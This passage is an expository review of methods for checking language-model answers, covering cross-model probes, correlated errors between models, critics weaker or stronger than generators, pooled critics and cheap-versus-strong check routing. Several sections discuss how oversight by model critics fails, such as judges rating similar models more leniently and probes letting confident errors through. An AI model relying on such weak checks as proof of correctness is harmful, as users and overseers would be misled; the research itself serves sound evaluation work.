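A better procedure can somewhat improve a model's checks of its own answers. In Jin and colleagues' method, MirageCheck, the model solves the problem again, and a fresh copy writes a neutral question about the image based on how the two answers differ. Another copy answers that question without seeing either answer, and the method keeps the original answer only if this observation supports it. Average balanced accuracy rose from about 56% to 61%, which is still low for a medical check.

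### Reading a second model's hidden states

Tan and colleagues' own remedy is a cross-model probe, which works in four steps:

1. The generator, M, answers a question.
2. A second model, V, reads the question and the answer but writes nothing.
3. A probe on V's hidden states, trained on labelled answers from M, gives the answer an error score, s_V.
4. The method mixes this with the error score from M's own probe, s_M.

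The final score is

score = (1 − λ)s_M + λs_V

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the researchers choose on held-out questions. At λ = 0 the score depends only on the generator's own probe, and at λ = 1 only on the second model's. Suppose the generator's probe gives a wrong answer a low error score of 0.2 and the second model's probe gives it 0.8. The mixed score is 0.5 at λ = 0.5 and 0.71 at λ = 0.85.

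The researchers tried four second models on self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on SciQ. The generator's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Its probe alone | Mixed score | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

The two 3B models are the most useful comparison for independence because their probes are equally good alone. Mixing in the Llama model gained 0.020 and mixing in the Qwen model gained 0.011, as expected if a model from another family makes less similar mistakes. The difference is small, though, and comes from one generator and one dataset, without confidence intervals. The larger models did better, but their gains reflect capability as well as independence.

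In the main experiment, the second model was Qwen2.5-14B for three of the four generators, and Llama-3.1-70B when Qwen2.5-14B was itself the generator. With probes trained and tested on the same dataset, mixing raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and from 0.91 to 0.94 on varying errors.

Mixing removed about 30% of the wrongly ordered pairs for both kinds of error. The gain looks larger on self-consistent errors because the probe had more room to improve there. The second model therefore improved the detector in general but did not close the gap between the two kinds of error.

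Some of the gain might come simply from averaging two probes. Luo and colleagues found that combining two ordinary probes on a single model added as much as 2.3 points. Tan and colleagues did not run that control, and their average gain on self-consistent errors was 5.7 points.

A second model's hidden states can also predict errors without containing the right answer. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict from the question alone whether a generator would answer correctly. The probes used hidden states from either the generator or another model, and the study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Another model's states worked as well as the generator's own for all three generators on mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions.

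The researchers attribute this to shared strengths and weaknesses. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. If each model were right on 70% of questions and their errors were independent, the figure would be 58%. A probe on a second model can therefore flag an answer because the question is hard for both models. The flag is still useful for detecting errors, but it doesn't show that the second model knows more than the first.

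On factual questions that only one of the two models got right, the generator's own states predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's states did, but there was no such advantage in mathematics. The generator's states therefore hold some information about its factual recall that the other model's states lack. This is a reason to combine the two scores rather than discard the generator's own, although Tan and colleagues' results with Qwen2.5-72B show that including it doesn't always help.

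Judges that write a verdict also do better on other models' answers than on their own. On medical images, *PROVE* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.821 when a separate model, GPT-5.4, checked the answers and 0.726 when models checked their own. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.65 on theirs, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger judge rather than from its independence.

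### Different models, same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same option when both answer a multiple-choice question wrong. They used published answers from 71 models on HELM, a Stanford benchmark, and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, pairs of models agreed on 60% of such questions, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face data, where most questions have ten options, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

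Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even in a regression that controlled for company and, where known, architecture and size. Some pairs agreed almost every time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. An operator who used these two as generator and critic would get almost no independence between their errors.

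These percentages exaggerate how much shared training matters, because random choice is too low a baseline. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two strangers would often choose the same one. Errors in the answer key also inflate the percentages, since two models that both give the true answer then count as making the same mistake. But whether the models share an error because of their training or because the option is tempting makes little difference to a critic that has to catch it.

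Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether models grow more alike as they improve. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each model were right at its usual rate, independently of the other, and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. For two models that are right 70% of the time on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If they agree on 64% of questions, their similarity is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

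The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. They describe this as mistakes growing more alike, but their measure also rises when two models get the same questions right. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, so their result does not have this problem.

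Similarity also affects how models grade each other's answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

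Correlated errors also occur outside multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. Across 15 models, the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models.

If n estimates have errors with correlation r, their average is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. Thirty answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.591 are therefore equivalent to 1.65 independent answers, and thirty with a correlation of 0.906 are equivalent to 1.10. A different model's errors are clearly more independent than those of a second sample from the same model, but still far from fully independent. A few questions with extreme magnitudes inflate a related correlation in this study,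 so 0.591 may also be too high.

### What the 9.6% counts

Tan and colleagues argue for using a second model on the grounds that different models rarely share self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Kim and colleagues' figure of 60% measures something different, so the two results need not conflict.

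| Study | Questions counted | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Those on which the first model makes a self-consistent error | The second model consistently gives the same wrong answer | 9.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Those that both models get wrong | Both choose the same wrong option | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Those that both models get wrong | Both choose the same wrong option | 42% |

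Kim and colleagues leave out every question that the second model gets right, while Tan and colleagues keep those questions and count them as non-matches. The 9.6% is the product of three shares: how often Llama is also wrong, how often it then gives the same wrong answer, and how often it repeats that answer in every sample. Hypothetical shares of 40%, 60% and 40% would give exactly 9.6%, so the two results are compatible. Free-form questions also allow many more wrong answers than the three on a Helm question, which makes matches rarer.

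The 9.6% overlap may even be evidence against independence. If Llama made self-consistent errors on 5% of all questions and its errors were unrelated to Qwen's, it would make them on about 5% of the questions Qwen got wrong, and it would give the same wrong answer as Qwen on even fewer.

The figure also doesn't mean that Llama would catch the other 90.4% of errors. A model judging an answer may accept one that it would never have written. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the models accepted many errors that other models had made. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B reached an AUROC of 0.874 on the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B, which is good but leaves many errors ranked below correct answers.

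The same breakdown shows that the trend towards more similar errors reduces the benefit of a better critic but does not necessarily cancel it. A better critic is wrong on fewer of the generator's errors, but when it is wrong, it is more likely to give the same answer. If the critic's error rate on these questions falls from 40% to 20% while the rate of matching rises from 60% to 80%, the share of the generator's errors that it reproduces falls from 24% to 16%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that combines how often both models are wrong with how often they give the same wrong answer. It also compares each pair with how often other models agree on a wrong answer to the same question, to account for wrong options that attract many models.

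Most of this evidence, apart from Tan and colleagues' figure, covers all errors, not only confident ones. Ding ran an exploratory check on confident errors with three Claude models from Anthropic. GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, but only at the two smaller sizes.

### Evidence that neither model supplied

A critic that can consult a source doesn't need to know the answer already. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a linear probe on an observer model, which reads a source text, a question and another model's answer but generates no text. The probe averages the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens, at a layer near the middle of the network, and predicts whether the answer contains a claim the source doesn't support. They say they know of no earlier probe on a separate model, but Tan and colleagues'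 cross-model probe already included one.

After training on 15,090 answers with human labels, the probe had an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894, depending on which of four observers it used. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer was unsupported gave only 0.42 to 0.73, though the researchers used a single prompt and did not tune it. The pooled scores somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because the generators made unsupported claims in anywhere from 9% to 56% of their answers, and a probe can raise its score by recognising a weak generator. With the best observer, the AUROC averaged 0.857 when calculated separately for each generator.

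Because the observer sees only text, the probe also works on generators whose hidden states are inaccessible. To estimate how much worse the probe does on an unfamiliar generator, Rathmayr and colleagues left one generator out of training and tested on its answers. They also removed the test's source texts from training, since other generators had answered from the same texts. The AUROC changed by between −0.018 and +0.013, and the researchers estimated the loss at no more than about 0.02.

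That estimate is based on six generators from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Newer models may make subtler unsupported claims. The study also doesn't include a probe on the generators' own hidden states, so it doesn't show how much accuracy one loses by probing an observer model instead.

The probe checks whether the source supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. It should therefore pass an answer that repeats a false statement from the source, and fail a true answer from the generator's memory if the source doesn't mention it. The method suits systems that answer from retrieved documents, but it can't check a trivia answer unless someone first finds a relevant text.

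Outside evidence also has to bear on the disputed point, and the critic has to be able to use it. Jin and colleagues tested this with 40 medical images, asking whether the centre of a labelled region lay in the left or right half, or the upper or lower half. Five models judged proposed answers, half of which were wrong. Their verdicts were correct in 48% of attempts with no added fact, 44% with a true but irrelevant coordinate, such as the region's vertical position when the question was about left and right, and 57% with the coordinate that settled the question. Even when given the deciding coordinate, the models often failed to draw a simple conclusion from it.

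The critic's evidence may also come from the same source as the generator's error. If a generator learned the wrong birth year for a composer from an online encyclopedia, a critic that checks the same encyclopedia will confirm the mistake.

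## Whether the critic must be more capable than the generator

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often use the strongest model they can get as the critic. One argument for this is that a critic with the same knowledge as the generator would also judge the generator's confident errors to be correct, so the critic must have more knowledge. If this argument held, no model could check the strongest one available.

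But the generator's hidden states contain some evidence of its confident errors. Wang's probes and those of Cheang and colleagues did better than chance on such errors using only these states. "The same knowledge" is also ambiguous. It can mean the same amount of knowledge or knowledge of the same facts, and two models with equal test scores may have learned different facts. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the critic needs some information about the disputed answer that the generator lacked or failed to use.

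### Capability, knowledge of the fact, and evidence

A less capable critic can still recognize a generator's error if it knows the disputed fact. Suppose a generator answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and a weaker critic answers 600 correctly. If the critic is right on 500 of the questions the generator got right and 100 of the 300 it got wrong, the critic knows the correct answer to a third of the questions the generator missed. These numbers are invented, but the critic's lower total score doesn't rule out this pattern.

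The weaker critic would also be wrong on 200 questions that the generator got right, so always taking the critic's answer would correct 100 errors and introduce 200. The critic is useful only if something indicates when to trust it, such as its own confidence or a further check.

A critic that has evidence to check against does not need to be highly capable or to know the fact already. If a generator gives a composer's birth year as 1712 and the parish register has 1710, a critic that has never encountered the composer can still compare the two numbers.

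A critic can also use a shortcut to check some answers. To reject the claim that 4,837 × 6,291 is 30,429,568, it only needs to notice that the last digits, 7 and 1, multiply to 7, so the product must end in 7. This check takes far less skill than the multiplication, but it would pass any wrong product that ends in 7.

### Stronger critics, stronger generators

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit of a critic by the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers the critic accepts minus the accuracy of all the generator's answers. For example, if three of a generator's five answers are correct, and the critic accepts two correct answers and one wrong one, accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

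The experiment paired Qwen-2 models of four sizes as generator and critic on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The generator produced 128 answers to each problem, and those the critic rated most likely to be correct were kept. The table gives the gap in points.

| Generator | 0.5B critic | 1.5B critic | 7B critic | 72B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
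| 7B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The gap generally grows with the size of the critic and shrinks with the size of the generator. Some of the decrease is unavoidable, because a generator that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points.

The table also contains counterexamples to the claim that a critic must be more capable than the generator. The 1.5B critic improved the 7B generator's accuracy by 5.3 points, slightly more than the 7B model did when it checked itself. The smaller critic lost that advantage when critics wrote out their reasoning and gave a score from 1 to 10, but it still improved accuracy by 1.6 points. The 7B critic improved the 72B generator's accuracy by 1.0 point under both methods. These gains cover all errors, and they may come mostly from errors that the generator makes only some of the time.

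Zhou and colleagues ran a larger comparison, in which 15 models each served as both generator and critic, judging one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning about texts. The models were GPT-4o and others with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The critics saw the question and the proposed solution, wrote out their reasoning and gave a verdict.

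Errors by stronger generators were much harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the difference isn't due to weaker generators failing on easier problems. According to the researchers, weak generators often contradict themselves or make other mistakes that are easy to see. Strong generators tend to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

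Two other factors may have contributed to the low 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, although the decline with generator strength appeared for nearly all critics. Mistakes in the answer key could also matter, because an answer marked wrong is more likely to be right if it came from a strong generator.

A strong generator's final output can contain fewer errors than a weak one's, even if its errors are harder to catch. Suppose a weak generator is wrong on 400 of 1,000 questions and a strong one on 100. At the rejection rates above, the critic would miss 128 of the weak generator's errors and 83 of the strong one's. But it would remove 272 errors from the weak generator's output and only 17 from the strong one's.

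### Where a stronger critic adds little

The benefit of a more capable critic also depends on how difficult the problem is. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by the average share of attempts that the 15 models got right, and a critic's capability by how often it solved the problems itself.

| Average success rate of the 15 models | Effect of a more capable critic |
|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | Small; balanced accuracy levels off near 65% in mathematics and stays flat in the other two areas |
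| 40% to 50% | Steady improvement, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80% to 90% | Steady improvement at first, then a steeper rise once the critic solves about 90% of the problems |

Critics often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. On hard problems, their own solutions were often wrong, which led them to reject correct answers. In the hard group, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the critic's own solution. A more capable critic therefore reduces false alarms as well as missed errors.

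The researchers also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as critics for mathematics. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when the generator was strong, because neither critic helped much in these cases. Each raised accuracy by at most about 10 points. An operator could save money by using the smaller critic there.

These results give reason to doubt that a sufficiently large critic will solve the problem. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter critic with GPT-4o helped little in the case that matters most here, where a strong generator's remaining errors are consistent and plausible. Zhou and colleagues did not separate those errors by the generator's confidence, so the figures could be worse for errors the generator repeats.

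### When checking is no easier than answering

Critics are most useful when checking an answer takes less work than finding it. Checking is no easier for a trivia question, because a model that never learned a person's birthplace can't tell whether a proposed city is correct.

Song and colleagues had each Qwen-2 model check its own answers to 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions. Accuracy before checking ranged from 6.5% for the smallest model to 41.5% for the largest. Checking changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every size and sometimes lowered it.

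This supports the argument that a critic with the same knowledge can't help, but only when the critic is the generator itself. The factual test didn't include a second model with different knowledge. It also used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", which may not reflect everything in its hidden states. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, using a trained probe to choose among a model's sampled answers to factual questions improved on greedy decoding.

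Sudoku should be a much better case for self-checking, since verifying a completed grid is easier than filling one in. Song and colleagues tested this on 288 puzzles with 4-by-4 grids. The 72B model solved 8.8% of them, and checking its own answers raised that by 17 points. For the three smaller models, the change was less than a tenth of a point. The rules were in the prompt, but the smaller models apparently couldn't apply them reliably. So a critic may need a minimum level of capability even when the check is simple.

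Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found the same division between tasks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which covers 37 models and nine benchmarks. Critics helped more with mathematics, Sudoku and logic problems than with science, social science and common-sense questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one.

Checking can even be harder than solving. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* finds that models are often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions and programming. They accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and they miss small errors in solutions that are nearly right. They judge more accurately when given explicit criteria.

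A comparison between solving and judging depends heavily on which wrong solutions the critic is given. Even a model that would have solved the problem correctly finds it hard to reject a solution with one altered step, but an incoherent solution is easy to reject without being able to solve the problem.

### Pooling weak critics

Several weak critics may judge answers more accurately together than any of them does alone. *Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen) combines more than 30 critics of 7 to 72 billion parameters, some of them reward models and others ordinary language models that write a verdict. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, individual critics were right between 43% and 62% of the time. When at least 20 of them agreed, their joint verdict was right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they split evenly.

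Weaver weights the critics by their reliability, which it estimates from how often they agree. A simple version shows how this works. Suppose half the answers are correct, and each critic is equally likely to misjudge a right answer and a wrong one. If a critic is right with probability p, let a = 2p − 1, so that a is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For two critics that agree with probability q, let c = 2q − 1. If their errors are independent, c is the product of their two values of a. Three critics give three such products, and

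a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

If the critics are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their a values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The pairwise products are 0.08, 0.12 and 0.24, and the formula recovers 0.2 for the first critic without an answer key.

This method overestimates the accuracy of critics that share errors, and so gives them too much weight. For example, if the first two critics often make the same mistakes, c₁₂ might be 0.24 instead of 0.08. The formula then gives the first critic an accuracy of 67% instead of 60%, and the second 85% instead of 70%. Weaver assumes that critics' errors are independent given the correct verdict, which the correlated errors described earlier make doubtful.

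Pooling nevertheless worked well on the benchmarks tested. Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B and used Weaver's pooled scores to pick one. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy was 42.9% for the first answer, 45.5% for the most common answer and 72.1% for Weaver's choice. Across all the tasks, Weaver averaged 87.7%, one point above OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model.

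This shows that a developer doesn't need a single critic that is more capable than the generator, but it leaves open whether much weaker critics would be enough, since some of the critics had 72 billion parameters and the generator had 70 billion. The researchers also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the pool's scores, and it kept up to 98.7% of the pool's accuracy. Like Gnosis, it is a small detector that does well after training on a narrow task, although it learned from larger critics.

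Weaver can choose a correct answer only if the generator has produced one. On 17.2% of the GPQA Diamond questions, none of Llama 70B's 100 answers was right. For the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was only 4.8%. Each question has four options, and the smaller model probably reached the right one at least once on more questions because its guesses varied more. The larger model may have repeated its errors, which would fit Tan and colleagues' finding that self-consistent errors make up a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes. For such errors, a critic can only prompt the system to withhold the answer or look elsewhere.

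### Retrieval and calculators

A critic that can look things up has a different task from one that relies on memory. It picks out the claim to check, finds a relevant passage and decides whether the passage supports the claim. Each step can go wrong, but none requires the critic to know the answer in advance.

In the October 2026 study by Rathmayr and colleagues, probes on observer models detected unsupported claims with AUROCs near 0.9, well above what the same observers scored when asked directly. Having the source was therefore not enough without a good way of using it.

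This is evidence that a separate model can check answers against a source, but it isn't a direct test of a weaker critic against a stronger generator. Such a test would compare the same observer with and without the source, on questions that the generator gets wrong and the observer couldn't answer from memory. The results may also be less useful in practice than one would expect from the AUROCs, because the researchers report weaker performance at fixed thresholds, and an operator whose generator makes unsupported claims at a different rate would have to set a new threshold. The training and test labels follow the same annotation rules, so the probe may have partly learned those rules.

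Calculators and logic checkers make a critic's verdict more reliable, but on a narrower range of claims. *Knowledge Augmented Complex Problem Solving with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes tools that do numerical computation, solve equations and transform expressions. A small model that passes an expression to such a tool can catch an arithmetic mistake by a much larger generator.

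The tool checks only what the critic gives it. In Yuan and colleagues' milk example, a calculator would confirm the multiplication by 30, so the critic has to notice that a week has seven days. A calculator could catch the computation errors in Wang's financial questions, but to catch a selection error, the critic has to return to the filing and find the right column.

### Checking the strongest generators

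A developer can't turn to a more capable critic for the strongest model available. Early results without one were poor. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) showed models a correct and an incorrect solution to the same olympiad problem and asked which was correct. DeepSeek's model beat random choice by 7%, o3-mini beat it by 2%, and the others did no better than chance.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder and more detailed test, *Hard2Verify*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the strongest models, write solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Human experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, counting a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake. The team used these marks to test 29 critics.

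The paper measures the share of correct steps that a critic accepts and the share of wrong steps that it catches, and reports the ordinary average and the harmonic mean of these two rates. The rates can be calculated from these averages, and the table gives the rates for five critics.

| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
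| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

Weak critics failed by accepting almost everything. Pandit and colleagues note that critics' performance roughly follows their ability to solve the same kind of problem, and suggest that a minimum level of that ability may be necessary. But size alone is a poor guide to a critic's performance, since gpt-oss-20B caught nearly six times as many wrong steps as Llama-3.3-70B.

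How long a critic reasons about an answer also matters. Moving gpt-oss-20B from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest raised the harmonic mean from about 60% to 71%. A majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments barely helped. The extra votes came from the same model with the same tendencies, while longer reasoning let it examine each step more closely.

GPT-5 caught fewer wrong steps in Gemini's solutions than in its own, so a model's own errors may not always be the hardest for it to catch. Gemini, too, did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been subtler. Both critics caught Claude's errors most easily.

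Pandit and colleagues are optimistic that a critic may not need to be as capable as the generator. They found that models usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they got right when generating. But a critic that accepts every step is right on exactly the share of steps that the generator got right. A critic only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones to score higher than that. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a weaker model could reliably check a stronger one.

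The better evidence for their optimism is how many errors the critics caught. A 20-billion-parameter model caught more than half of the wrong steps in solutions by leading models, and GPT-5 caught about four-fifths without help from a more capable model. But GPT-5 missed the rest, and an olympiad proof is valid only if every step is. A formal proof checker could provide certainty, if someone first translates the proof into a language it accepts.

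### Capability against independence

Results from Lu and colleagues suggest that a strong model's capability helps most when the model checks a generator from another family. They define a critic's gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. If a generator is correct 60% of the time, and a critic accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, then 82% of the accepted answers are correct and the gain is 22 percentage points.

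Among the 21 post-trained models, gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from others in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Stronger models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Critics were more likely to accept a wrong answer when their own solutions resembled the generator's.

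Some of this pattern may come from differences in generator strength. A strong model checking itself faces a strong generator, but when it checks other families, it faces generators of all sizes, including weak ones whose errors are easier to catch. Strong reasoning models also already check their work while answering, so a second check by the same model may have few errors left to catch. The researchers searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

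Gutiérrez (2026) gives a formula for weighing capability against independence in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*. Let b be the share of the generator's errors in a common blind spot, where the critic has no chance of noticing them. Let d be the share of the remaining errors that it catches. If a caught error is always removed, the share that survives is

b + (1 − b)(1 − d)

In an invented example, a weak but fairly independent critic might have b = 0.1 and d = 0.5. It would miss the 10% of errors in the blind spot and half of the other 90%, or 55% in total. A stronger critic that shares more of the generator's mistakes might have b = 0.5 and d = 0.9. It would miss the 50% in the blind spot and a tenth of the rest, which is also 55%.

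The two critics differ when the operator adds more of each kind. Suppose the extra critics share the original's blind spot but judge independently outside it, and the system removes an answer if any critic objects.

| Number of critics | Errors surviving, b = 0.1 and d = 0.5 | Errors surviving, b = 0.5 and d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 33% | 51% |
| 3 | 21% | 50% |

Adding critics cannot bring the survival rate below b. To reduce b, the operator needs something the existing critics lack, such as a document, a tool, a human expert or a model with different training data. Extra critics also raise more false alarms. If each independently rejects 10% of correct answers, three together reject 27%.

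Gutiérrez also allows for flagged errors that the system fails to repair. If it repairs only half of them, the share of errors that survive either critic alone rises from 55% to about 78%. Asking the generator again is especially unlikely to repair self-consistent errors, because it usually repeats the answer. The system can withhold the answer instead, but then the user doesn't get one.

The formula treats b and d as separate, but changing the critic usually affects both. A more capable model may have learned facts that a weaker one lacks, which removes errors from the blind spot. It may also have learned more of the same falsehoods as the generator. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the large second models improved detection more than the 3B models did, even though one of the 3B models came from a different family than the generator. On present evidence, greater independence doesn't reliably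 make up for a large loss of capability.

### Which answers the critic sees

A common way to save money is to run a cheap probe on every answer and send only the suspicious ones to an expensive critic. This works badly for the errors the probe is worst at detecting, because even a perfect critic can't catch an error in an answer it never receives.

Suppose a generator gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct, 240 are unassociated errors and 60 are associated errors, which are driven by a strong learned link to the subject. The probe flags 10% of the correct answers, 80% of the unassociated errors and 15% of the associated ones. These rates are all invented.

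| | Correct | Unassociated errors | Associated errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 700 | 240 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Probe flags | 70 | 192 | 9 | 271 |
| Probe passes | 630 | 48 | 51 | 729 |

The 729 answers that the probe passes contain 99 errors, 51 of which are associated. If the critic checks only flagged answers, those 99 errors reach users no matter how capable it is.

Now suppose a mediocre second model also reads all 1,000 answers. It flags 20% of the correct ones, 60% of the unassociated errors and 50% of the associated errors. Within each group, its flags are independent of the probe's. An answer goes to the expensive check if either the probe or the second model flags it. The table shows the results if the expensive check is always right.

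| Arrangement | Expensive checks | Errors that remain | Associated errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check what the probe flags | 271 | 99 | 51 |
| Also check 180 of the other answers at random | 451 | 75 | 38 |
| Check what the probe or second model flags | 451 | 45 | 26 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The mediocre model removes more than half of the errors that a perfect critic would miss if it checked only flagged answers. It also does better than the same number of random checks. It helps because its mistakes differ from the probe's, so the benefit would shrink if it tended to accept the same associated errors.

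### Combining weak and strong checks

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study how to divide the work between a weak check, which uses few resources, and a strong check, which uses more. The weak check gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The strong check, such as human inspection or running a program, determines whether the answer is correct. They prove that if the scores are calibrated, the best policy uses two thresholds. It accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the strong check.

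For example, suppose a strong check has a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 10, and rejecting a correct one has a loss of 4. For an answer with a score of W, the expected loss is 10(1 − W) for accepting it and 4W for rejecting it. Accepting has the lowest expected loss when W is above 0.9, rejecting does when W is below 0.25, and a strong check does in between. The system therefore accepts every answer with a score of 0.95, including the one in twenty that is a confident error.

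Real scores may not be calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues adjust the thresholds as results come in. Suppose the operator wants at most 15% of wrong answers to score above the upper threshold. Each time a strong check shows that an answer is wrong, the threshold rises by 0.85 of a step if the answer scored above it, or falls by 0.15 of a step if the answer scored below it. These movements balance when 15% of wrong answers score above the threshold.

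For this to work, the system must send some high-scoring answers to the strong check at random. Otherwise, the wrong answers it accepted would go undetected. If it checks 5% of them, each error it finds counts as 20, to make up for those it didn't check. In the routing example, checking 5% of the 729 answers that the probe passed would take about 36 checks and find about five errors. This would catch few errors directly and give only a rough estimate of the total, but over many thousands of answers it would show how many errors the probe was missing.

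The Sudoku experiment checked each digit as the model proposed it. With a strong check at every step, the model solved 44.2% of puzzles and used 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The combined method solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, and the weak check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest of the MATH problems tested, the combined method reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% at 2.8. The savings were smaller there because the weak scores separated right and wrong answers less clearly. Even the strong check left more than half the Sudoku puzzles unsolved, because rejecting a wrong digit doesn't ensure that the model will find the right one.

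The method controls the average rate of wrongly accepted answers, not the rate for each kind of error. In the routing example, a 15% limit would let the system accept 45 of the 300 errors. All 45 could be associated errors, in which case the system would meet the target while accepting three-quarters of that group. Kiyani and colleagues propose thresholds that depend on the question and answer as well as the score, but leave that to future work.
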